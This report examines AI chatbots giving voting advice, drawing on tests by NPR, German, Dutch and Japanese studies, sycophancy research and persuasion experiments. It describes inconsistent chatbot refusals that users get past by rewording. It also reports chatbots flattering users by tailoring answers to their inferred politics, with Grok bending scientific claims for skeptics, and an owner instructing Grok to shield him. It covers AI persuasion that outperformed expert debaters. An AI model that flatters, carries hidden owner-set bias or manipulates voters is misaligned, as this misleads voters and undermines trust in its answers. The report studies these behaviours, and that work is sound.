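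A chatbot's ranking can hurt a candidate even if nobody at the company intended it. Stocktonia, a local news site in California, describes a case study of what chatbots wrote about Tom Steyer, who spent more than $200 million of his own money on the primary for governor and finished third. He did poorly in ranked lists about affordability for working people, and according to the study, the chatbots' answers contributed to his defeat. That is hard to establish from the lists alone, because they don't show how many voters saw them or changed their minds.

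Chatbots also give tactical advice, such as which of two acceptable candidates to support in a crowded race. Robert Siebelink asked Claude for such advice in the same primary.

Rankings and tactical advice are hard to separate in a real conversation. In *Use AI This Election*, Alexander reproduces Claude's answer about the race for California school superintendent. Claude ranked Al Muratsuchi first, mainly on policy, then added that he was reasonably likely to reach the November runoff and that a vote for somebody who finishes fourth accomplishes nothing. Alexander had asked for advice but had not mentioned tactics. A company that wanted to allow rankings but forbid tactical advice would have to train its model to omit that remark, although many voters would find it useful.

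### NPR's test in New York

Katie McQue tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI for NPR's November 2 report, using New York's races for governor, attorney general, comptroller, state senate and state assembly. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, NPR invented three voters: a liberal in Brooklyn who cared most about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn worried about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations.

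All five chatbots declined to recommend candidates when first asked. Gemini continued to refuse all three voters. After two or three messages, the other four gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider, based on their stated preferences, but gave no list to the independent. Grok first wrote that it "can't and won't" tell the user whom to vote for, then gave a list in reply to a follow-up. Tim Chambers of Dewey Square Group, the firm behind the large October audit of chatbots' accuracy, reviewed the transcripts for NPR. His team calls such answers "leaky refusals".

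The independent's result is unlikely to be luck. Excluding Gemini, four chatbots were each paired with three voters, and four of those 12 pairings produced lasting refusals, all for the independent. If the refusals had been distributed at random, the chance of all four going to the same voter would be 1 in 165.

The test can't show the cause, because the independent differed from the other two in both party and issue. The issue seems the more likely explanation. Abortion and gun regulation divide the parties so clearly that a list for either partisan is close to a list of one party's nominees. But every candidate promises to lower the cost of living, so a chatbot that chose for the independent would have had to judge whose plan was better.

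If that's right, the chatbots recommended candidates where their advice mattered least. A liberal in Brooklyn who cares most about abortion rights needs little help finding the Democrats on a November ballot. The chatbots still refused to recommend candidates to the voter whose choice was open. Party labels don't help voters choose in a primary or a nonpartisan contest for judge, and NPR didn't test those races.

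Google blocked Gemini from answering election questions in 2024, but Gemini's consistency shows that a company can keep a chatbot from recommending candidates without going that far. Gemini still made Lisa Veldran a table comparing the candidates for governor of Wisconsin. But a test with three invented voters in one state is too small to show that Gemini always refuses to recommend a candidate.

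### The companies' replies

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told NPR that ChatGPT is "designed to be objective by default", and that an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" doesn't represent how most voters use it. Most voters probably don't try to get around a refusal. But Mia Taylor and Chris Johnson, who were only trying to fill in their ballots in the spring, each got past a refusal by rewording the question, as people do when the first answer doesn't help.

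Anthropic's Michael Aciman said that Claude framed the two lists it gave NPR as responses to the criteria in the prompts. He also said the company had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve how it handles requests for voting advice. His description of the lists is fair, and it implies that ranking candidates by a voter's own criteria is acceptable. If so, Claude had no reason to refuse at first. The update suggests that Anthropic wasn't satisfied with how Claude handled these requests either.

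Outsiders can check such an update only in part. Anthropic publishes the core instructions for its website and mobile apps in *System Prompts*, and notes there that updates to them don't apply to the API. The software developer Simon Willison found that Claude also receives instructions that aren't on that page, including guidelines for web search. And reading the instructions wouldn't show whether Claude follows them. Anthropic could show this by publishing how often Claude named candidates before and after the change.

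Meta's spokesperson said the company had spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over the past decade, which doesn't explain why Meta AI gave out lists. SpaceX did not respond.

Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". A language model can't easily meet that standard, because its answers to the same question vary. Pew's October survey implies that between eight and nine million adults wanted a chatbot's suggestions about how to choose. If each had asked once for a name and chatbots had refused 99% of the time, about 85,000 people would still have received one.

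Ahmed's standard is also about treating voters equally. If a chatbot refuses at first but gives in when pressed, a persistent voter gets a list while one who accepts the first answer gets nothing, and neither learns what the company's rule is.

### The case for refusing

A single chatbot's errors may not cancel out the way many errors do when people take advice from friends, newspapers and unions. Suppose 100,000 undecided voters each follow the advice they get. If the advice is as random as a coin toss, it will typically create a winning margin of around 300 votes. If one chatbot advises them all and names candidate A 52% of the time, A gains a margin of 4,000 votes.

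Some evidence suggests that chatbots share a leftward lean. The New Republic describes a May 2025 study in which Stanford and Dartmouth researchers asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate chatbots' political answers. The raters, including Democrats, saw nearly every major model as leaning left. The Washington Post got a similar result in June 2026, except that Gemini presented both sides far more often than the others. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions*, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than other chatbots in the Post's test but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

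These studies tested answers to political questions, and a political lean in those answers may not carry over to advice based on a voter's own criteria. The New Republic adds that people sometimes label chatbots left-wing for declining to confirm a conspiracy theory.

In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Andrew Hall of Stanford describes a test of voting advice itself, in which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and the older GPT-4o Mini advised 36,300 invented voters in Japan's 2026 snap election. The models sent left-leaning voters overwhelmingly to the Japanese Communist Party, which held about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house, although several other parties had similar positions on the issues tested. When Hall repeated the basic experiment with newer models, including Claude, he got much the same result, whereas human advisers would be unlikely to all pick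 the same small party.

Owners can also change a chatbot's answers for everyone at once. The New Republic describes an edit instructing Grok not to name Elon Musk, who controls the company that makes Grok, as a top spreader of misinformation. In July 2025, TechCrunch found that Grok 4 searched Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. A similar edit to a chatbot's instructions before an election could bias its advice in hundreds of races, and voters could not easily notice.

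A newspaper's owner can impose an endorsement too, but readers generally know which way the paper leans. Adam Berinsky, one of the MIT project's leaders, told Hsu that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source. A voter who thinks a chatbot is neutral will discount its advice less than they would a party's mailer.

### The case for answering

Matching voters to candidates by stated criteria is an old practice. An environmental group's voter guide does it for one issue. Voting advice applications are websites that do it for many issues by comparing a voter's answers to a policy questionnaire with the parties' positions. Hall notes that nearly seven million people used the Dutch site StemWijzer in the week before the 2017 election, and that Germany's Wahl-O-Mat drew over 21 million in 2021.

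In some countries, a single system such as StemWijzer or Wahl-O-Mat already advises millions of voters. These systems use structured, comparable data about the parties and ask every voter the same questions, whereas a chatbot may weigh the same candidates differently from one conversation to the next.

The more practical argument is about what voters would do if a chatbot refused to recommend a candidate. Alexander wrote that if he didn't have an hour or two for research, he would trust Claude's endorsement over a party-line vote, newspaper or advocacy-group endorsements, or picking the funniest name. A refused voter may fall back on one of these or switch to a chatbot that refuses less. None of the 2026 audits followed voters after a refusal, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one for contests at the bottom of a long ballot.

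Hall also argues that refusing leaves chatbots too cautious to be useful. When he asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a Florida congressional race, it declined, explained the election, and offered to compare the candidates with his values. The comparison repeated what the candidates said about themselves. If one claimed to care about affordability, the model reported it without checking the candidate's voting record or donors, which rewards whoever has the best marketing.

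Hall wants an adviser that accepts the voter's stated values but tests each candidate's claims against independent evidence. It would separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, and tell the voter when it had too little information. Hall has consulting income from Meta and Forum AI, which both have a commercial interest in how chatbots handle politics. His own Japanese results also suggest that the chatbots of early 2026 were not ready to advise voters this way. He makes a good case for building a better adviser, but not for letting existing chatbots recommend candidates freely.

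The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The worry about one company influencing millions of votes is strongest when a chatbot names its own favorite. The comparison with voter guides doesn't justify that, though it does support ranking candidates by the voter's criteria, at least when the chatbot shows its evidence. A company could publish a rule that allows such rankings but bars the chatbot from naming a favorite, and outsiders could then test whether the chatbot followed it. At present, a voter may get a refusal and a ranking in the same conversation.

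Tactical advice also risks being self-fulfilling. If a chatbot tells every moderate Democrat that only one candidate can win, enough of them may back that candidate to make it true. A newspaper's forecast can have the same effect, but it is public, so rival forecasters can dispute it, whereas a chatbot gives its forecast in private.

### Consumer law and political pressure

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. agency that polices deceptive business practices, addressed a related issue in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers an AI system's output against their reasonable expectations, though truthfully disclosing the model's aims may prevent this. The FTC voted 2–0 to seek public comment through July 31. Such a statement explains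 how an agency interprets existing law and doesn't create a new offense.

The theory would apply to voting advice if a company advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly tuning it to favor one party. Public promises like "objective by default" would then count against the company. The theory fits NPR's lists poorly, because a voter who gives criteria and gets a ranking based on them has received what they asked for.

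Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The New Republic complains that the Trump administration would decide what counts as ideological, and that the proposal mentions Grok's maker only as an example of a company advertising accuracy. Fortune (2025) describes a related order from July 2025 that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". The order doesn't cover voters' conversations, but the companies that want federal contracts also make the chatbots voters use.

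New York's attorney general, Letitia James, warned voters before an earlier election not to rely on chatbots for information on where, when or how to vote, according to LI Life Politics' *AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information*.

In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey argued that this might be consumer fraud under Missouri law. Even if that argument would fail in court, such a letter gives a company a reason to make its chatbot refuse to rank politicians, whether or not refusing helps voters.

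## Matching a voter to a candidate, and telling voters what they want to hear

Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, rank parties with arithmetic that anyone can check. Besides the voter's positions, a typical site asks how much each issue matters. It measures how far the voter is from each party or candidate on each issue, then takes an average in which the important issues count for more:

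distance = (w₁ × |x₁ − z₁| + w₂ × |x₂ − z₂| + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the candidate's position, and w is the weight the voter gives the issue. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A distance of 0 means complete agreement, and the candidate with the smallest distance ranks first.

Suppose there are three issues, each scored from 0 (strongly against) to 4 (strongly in favor), and the first counts double. The voter is at 4, 1 and 2. Candidate A is at 2, 1 and 2, so A's distance from the voter is (2 × 2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.0. Candidate B is at 3 on both the second and third issues but has never mentioned the first. B's distance depends on how the site handles the missing position.

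| Treatment of B's missing position | A's distance | B's distance | Closer candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the issue out for B | 1.0 | 1.5 | A |
| Assume the midpoint, 2 | 1.0 | 1.75 | A |
| Assume the usual position of B's party, 4 | 1.0 | 0.75 | B |

B ranks first only if B's real position on the issue the voter cares about most is above 3.5, so recommending B depends on a guess about that position. It also depends on the weights, because A would be closer to the voter (0.67 against 1.0) if all three issues counted equally, even with the party's usual position filled in for B.

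Leaving the issue out favors candidates who stay silent on it. If A had never mentioned the first issue, A's distance would have been 0, a perfect match.

The designers of a voting advice application have to settle such questions in advance, while a chatbot doesn't show how it settles them and may not calculate a distance at all. If a voter writes that housing "matters a lot," the chatbot also has to determine whether to count it twice or five times as much as policing.

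### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) compared a chatbot model's advice with this kind of calculation, using a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents gave their positions, from 1 to 11, on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy versus economic growth, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5.

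The researchers gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash in tables of 20 voters and told it to name the party each person should vote for. They didn't give it the voters' age, education or past vote. For comparison, they calculated which of seven parties was closest to each voter, using party positions from a survey of political scientists.

Gemini chose the party closest to their views for 68% of voters. For just over half of all voters, its choice was closer to their views than the party they had voted for. It chose the party they had voted for in just over a third of cases, and one further from their views in about 12%.

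The result for just over half is less impressive than it sounds. The study's measure covers only three issues and ignores other reasons for people's votes, such as pensions, local loyalties or trust in a party's leader. Any competent method that uses only the same three issues will therefore score better than real votes. The 68% is more informative because Gemini and the calculation had the same information about each voter.

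Gemini's errors varied by party. It recommended the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) to 29% of the voters, about one and a half times as often as the calculation did. Just under 15% of the sample reported voting for the AfD. Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit voting for the party, but that wouldn't explain the gap between Gemini and the calculation, because the calculation doesn't use reported votes. Gemini recommended Die Linke, a left-wing party, to under 2% of voters, compared with 5% in the calculation. It also hardly ever chose the BSW, a newer party that is hard to place as left or right.

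Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the calculation had matched with the center-right CDU/CSU or the pro-business FDP. Most of Die Linke's lost matches went to the center-left SPD. Gemini therefore often recommended the wrong party, but usually one on the correct side of politics.

When the researchers repeated the whole test, Gemini recommended the same party as before to 85% of voters. Its advice differed for the other 15%, but the parties' totals barely changed, so the skew towards the AfD remained.

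Atkinson and Saproza still see a case for using chatbots this way. Voting advice applications mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics, while chatbots are built into apps that many others use every day. The potential gain from Gemini's advice was 43% larger for voters with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. A chatbot also lets voters raise their own issues instead of answering a fixed questionnaire.

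The researchers' main objection to chatbots is their lack of transparency. Critics can examine and dispute the method behind Wahl-O-Mat, but nobody can fully trace why Gemini recommended the AfD to a particular voter. The researchers warn that a chatbot could be used to manipulate voters while appearing neutral. People with little interest in politics stand to gain the most from a chatbot's help, but they are also the least likely to notice when a recommendation is wrong.

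Chatbots would probably do worse in real conversations than in this test. Few voters describe their views as numbers from 1 to 11, and many would use an account that has a history of other conversations.

### The Dutch test, and why voters end up with the same parties

The Dutch data protection authority found a similar problem a year earlier, when it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot before the Netherlands' parliamentary election of October 29, 2025. The authority invented 1,500 voters and asked the chatbots for the three parties that best matched each one, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). It compared the answers with those of two established Dutch sites, StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

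According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA, with right-leaning voters directed to the PVV and left-leaning voters to GroenLinks-PvdA.

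The 56% doesn't by itself prove a skew, because it depends on the views the authority gave its invented voters. Better evidence is that the chatbots almost never put four other parties, the CDA, BBB, SGP and DENK, first, even for a voter whose views exactly matched one of them. The CDA was hardly obscure, since The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that it was among the parties closing in on the PVV in the polls.

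The authority stressed that nobody had biased the chatbots deliberately and attributed the bias to the way they work. It urged voters not to use them for voting advice and asked the companies to prevent such use. It argued that AI systems that give voting advice should have to meet the European Union's strict rules for high-risk AI.

In Andrew Hall's test in Japan, chatbots overwhelmingly directed left-leaning voters to the Communist Party. The skew favored the far left there, the far right in Germany, and one party on each side in the Netherlands. The tests used different models, but a single political lean is unlikely to explain all three results. In each country, the chatbots concentrated voters with similar views in one party.

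Atkinson and Saproza suggest several possible causes. One is that a model may choose the party most firmly on the voter's side of an issue instead of the closest party. On an 11-point immigration scale, where 6 is the midpoint and higher scores are more restrictive, a voter at 8 is one point from a party at 7 and three points from a party at 11, but such a model would choose the party at 11. That would explain the results for the AfD and the PVV, but Die Linke should then also have received more recommendations, and it received fewer.

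Models may also favor parties that appear often in their training data. That fits the AfD, the PVV and Die Linke, but is less convincing for Japan's small Communist Party. Or Gemini may have placed some German parties differently from the experts. If it rated the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than the experts did, it would have matched more voters who wanted restrictions with the AfD. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

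This kind of error is less likely in American general elections, because most have only two serious candidates. Primaries are more like the European contests. A chatbot that always recommended the same candidate to progressives could matter a great deal in a primary as crowded as California's for governor.

### Why training can make a chatbot agreeable

The German skew affected voters who had told Gemini only their policy views, whereas sycophancy depends on what the user seems to want. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "perspective sycophancy" for answers that mirror a user's viewpoint excessively. Some mirroring is what a voter asks for, so the word "excessively" matters.

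The usual explanation is how developers train chatbots. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes three stages. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. It then learns to reply to questions by training on sample questions and answers. In the third stage, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, typically four to nine, and people rank them. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that the second model scores its answers highly.

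People tend to rank agreeable answers higher, so the chatbot learns to agree, even if no one intended it to. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this third stage can make sycophancy worse. The risk seems greatest when raters can't easily check the facts, such as a claim about a county assessor's record, because they can still tell whether the answer is pleasant to read.

Companies can also train chatbots out of telling users what they want to hear, and many chatbots now contradict users who repeat well-known falsehoods. This training is harder when the chatbot's answer contains nothing false.

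### True facts that mislead

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Rafael Batista, whom NPR interviewed, and Thomas Griffiths use probability to explain how selected facts could mislead even a careful reasoner.

Suppose a voter is 50% sure that a council member sincerely wants more housing, and believes that a sincere supporter is twice as likely as an insincere one to cast any particular vote for housing. Because the voter seems to like this candidate, the chatbot lists three such votes and leaves out three votes against housing. Each listed vote doubles the odds, taking them from 1:1 to 8:1, so the voter is now 89% sure. If each vote against housing halves the odds, the full record would have left the voter at 50%.

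Every fact in the chatbot's answer was true, so a fact-check would have found nothing wrong. The voter's only mistake was assuming that the three votes were a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that people in this position become more confident in whatever they first believed, without getting closer to the truth on average.

The researchers tested the idea on 557 people, using GPT-5.1 and a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. A natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both the real rule and that wrong guess, so seeing it doesn't help the player tell them apart.

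When GPT-5.1 chose further examples as it ordinarily would, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and participants' average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When participants saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. GPT-5.1's ordinary behavior had about the same effect as telling it to confirm people's guesses.

The danger to voters is plausible, but the number-puzzle experiment doesn't establish it. Voters have stronger opinions than people solving a puzzle, and they hear from opponents, friends and advertisements as well as a chatbot. Batista and Griffiths say it is unclear whether the effect would be weaker or stronger in politics. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents its evidence as a reason to worry less about sycophantic AI constantly confirming what people believe.

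### Answers that vary with the user

The MIT project led by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III suggests that answers can vary by user. According to Hsu, the team did not draw firm conclusions because it was still developing ways to analyze the data rigorously.

Their caution is sensible, because chatbots' answers also vary for the same user. Gemini changed its recommendation for 15% of the German voters when nothing about them had changed. To show that a chatbot treats two kinds of voter differently, researchers have to find that its answers differ more between the two kinds than across repeated answers to the same voter.

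Podimata also co-authored *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025), which put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily over about four months of the 2024 campaign. Another co-author, Sarah Cen, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots might do better to start with a fairly generic political answer and let the user shape it through further conversation. Scott Alexander's experience in California supports this, because after he briefly described himself, Claude steered him away from Republicans more than he wanted.

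A chatbot may adapt its answers to a voter's politics even if the voter doesn't mention politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test of two ChatGPT features, memory and custom instructions, that carry information from one conversation to the next. The researchers entered statements typical of Democrats or Republicans, then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it inferred. When it had no information about the user, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users.

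Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, measured much larger shifts in April 2026. They gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. With no information about the asker, the models answered more like Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

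By the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. The difference appears smaller in the simple percentages, which fell 28 to 62 points for the Republican and rose 10 to 17 for the Democrat. The models also had less room to move left because they started on the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. Even with no information about the asker, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The researchers conclude that the left lean in many earlier tests came partly from models adjusting their answers to suit the tester, whom they took to be an academic. But a model's answer about what the asker wants is weak evidence of how it produced its other answers. Some models may also have read "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers accept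 that this probably explains part of the shift.

Timoneda's July 2026 test was closer to ordinary use. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users gradually revealed their views through small talk before asking a question. Answers on abortion that took a position were scored from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers, which averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. Grok 4.3 took a position in only 15%, averaging about 4 for strong liberals and close to 0 for strong conservatives. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma 4, an open model separate from the Gemini app, always declined to take a position.

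All the models adapted to the user when the subject was pineapple on pizza. Timoneda reasonably concludes that chatbots can adapt to anyone and that their restraint on political subjects comes from developers' choices. Those choices can change quickly. On abortion, Grok 3, which Timoneda tested in February, moved towards both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives.

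Anthropic's even-handedness test could easily miss the pattern in Claude's answers, because it doesn't vary the information the model gets about the person asking. An average score can also hide such differences. If a refusal counts as neutral, a chatbot that refuses everyone and one that answers only conservatives may both appear centrist.

### Separating adaptation, flattery and political lean

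The matching formula shows where a chatbot should stop adapting to a voter. The voter's values should determine the positions, x, and the weights, w, but the candidate's position, z, should be the same whoever asks. When Mia Taylor asked Claude for progressive groups' voter guides, she was setting her own criteria, and Claude was right to follow them. Researchers sometimes call following a user's criteria in this way steerability.

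A chatbot goes from matching to flattery when it changes its account of the candidate to suit the voter. It might describe the same vote on a housing bill as bold to a supporter and reckless to an opponent, or mention it to only one of them. A fixed political lean would instead distort the account in the same direction for everybody. Matching, flattery and a fixed lean can all occur in one answer, and a voter who sees only that answer can't tell them apart.

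Researchers could separate them by changing one thing at a time and repeating each question often enough to rule out chance.

| Behavior | What to change | What to keep the same | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to values | The voter's positions and weights | The candidates and their records | The ranking changes, but the facts about each candidate don't |
| Flattery | Which candidate the voter claims to like | The voter's positions and weights | The ranking or the choice of facts follows the voter's favorite |
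| Fixed lean | Which party's label each invented candidate carries | Every policy position | One party's candidates do better with identical positions |

The German study rules out the possibility that Gemini was flattering voters by choosing their favorite party, because it didn't know how anyone had voted. The AfD's advantage could still come from a political lean in Gemini, a mistake about party positions or a different method of matching voters to parties. Replacing the parties' names with letters and supplying their positions would help distinguish these explanations. If the advantage disappeared, the cause would be something Gemini associated with the names.

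The abortion results are harder to interpret because a user who opposes abortion has revealed both a value and the answer they would like to hear. A model that moves towards them could be adapting to that value or flattering them. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) examines how a party label and a stated opinion can each shift an answer on its own. A good test would also vary the two separately.

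The results on climate change are clearer, because whether humans are causing it doesn't depend on anyone's values. In Timoneda's test, five of the six models kept to the scientific consensus whenever they took a position. Grok 4.3's agreement with the consensus averaged 9.6 out of 10 with no information about the user, but 6.8 with strong skeptics. This is the best evidence of flattery in these studies, because the user's opinion changed what Grok presented as fact.

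None of these tests asked about candidates in the midterms, and no published test seems to have varied only which candidate the voter claimed to like. Voters can try a rough version themselves by turning off the chatbot's memory, opening two new conversations, and asking the same question about a race while claiming to lean towards a different candidate in each. Some differences will be due to chance, so the test is worth repeating. But if the chatbot leaves out the favored candidate's worst votes in each conversation, it is probably telling the voter what they want to hear.

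## What chatbot conversations do to knowledge and votes

An inaccurate or flattering answer can affect an election only if it changes what voters know, whether they vote or whom they choose. To measure these changes, researchers randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot and compare them with people who did something else.

### Chatbots built to inform

The researchers who built the Ballotpedia-based voter guide in 2024 tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. They preregistered the experiment, committing to their methods before collecting data. One group used the guide, and the other used whatever source of election information its members preferred. According to Stanford Impact Labs, people who used the guide expressed a stronger intention to vote and less partisan hostility, and they chose candidates who better matched their policy views.

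This was a demanding comparison because the other group also had information and could pick a source it knew. But Stanford Impact Labs reports only the direction of these effects, not their size, so they may be small. An intention to vote is also easier to change than turnout, since many people who say in surveys that they will vote don't.

A chatbot can teach people about parties without changing how they feel about them. Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto worked with Yamil Velez and others on a chatbot that drew its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. In three experiments, nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35 discussed their own priorities with it. Macdonald (2026), writing for the university, reports that participants' knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on other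 issues. Their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. The largest experiment, with 2,000 people, took place close to the 2024 presidential election, and Sevi suspects polarization discouraged participants from aligning with either party.

The two teams' results could both be right, because a better-informed voter may choose a different candidate in a primary or a judicial race and still like the same party as before.

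Both of these tools relied on checked sources, unlike the chatbots most voters use. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with ordinary chatbots run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers asked 1,147 people in Britain to research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the rest used a search engine. Everyone rated true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after doing the research.

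Doing research widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by about a quarter of a point. The chatbot and search groups differed by only 0.02 points, but the plausible range for that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13 points, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The chatbot group took about 18 minutes, two fewer than the search group.

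In another experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to flatter or persuade users, and participants learned as much as they did from the ordinary version. This is some evidence against Rafael Batista's worry about flattery, but the experiment measured belief in particular facts, not how sure people became of their choices.

Doing research also moved people's own opinions in a progressive direction, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. A voter who moves left after talking to a chatbot may therefore be responding to information that a search engine would also have given them.

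These experiments used national subjects with plenty of good sources. In the 2026 accuracy audits, chatbots did worst on local details and recent changes in the law, so voters might learn less, or learn wrong things, about a local race such as county assessor.

Chatbots can also inform voters about election rumors, but a plain article may work nearly as well. For *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,432 registered voters in the last days of the 2024 campaign. Some received AI-written rebuttals of rumors about voter fraud or voter rolls, while a control group received material on other election topics. Everyone then read real articles making the false claims. The rebuttals reduced belief in the rumors, and the reduction persisted among the 4,385 people who answered again about a week after the election.

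Nine in ten participants used a chatbot, and one in ten read an article containing the same information. Both countered the rumors about equally well, but so few people read the article that the experiment could have missed a modest difference. For a campaign or an election office, an article is much cheaper and easier to check.

### Chatbots told to persuade

Two papers published in December 2025, both co-authored by David Rand, showed that chatbots could change political opinions when researchers told them to. In the *Nature* paper, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 21 people who had said they would not vote for Harris said they would after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot. The pro-Trump chatbot persuaded one in 35 of those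 who had said they would not vote for Trump.

AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that, on average, chatbots moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020, and likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans had probably formed firmer opinions of Trump than Canadians and Poles had of their own candidates.

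*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the effects would appear in real political settings (Nature Asia, 2025).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the companion paper in *Science*, had a far larger sample of nearly 77,000 British voters, who discussed more than 700 political topics. It reports that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

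Newer models can do this too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Beating champion debaters

Television ads are a weak comparison for AI because they can't respond to the viewer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who argue well. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political.

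Randomly chosen online workers raised agreement by 4.7 points more than the control chat did, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models raised it by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

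The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After about eight hours of this coaching, they reached 9.7 points, still about 4 behind the AI.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under those limits, its checkable factual claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more.

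Experiments on conspiracy beliefs partly support this explanation. According to *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot told to persuade without evidence did much worse than the others. But telling a chatbot to be brief, which cut its claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation, didn't detectably weaken its effect. Eighteen is still more than the slowed-down AI made against the debaters, so extra claims may matter less after the first dozen or so.

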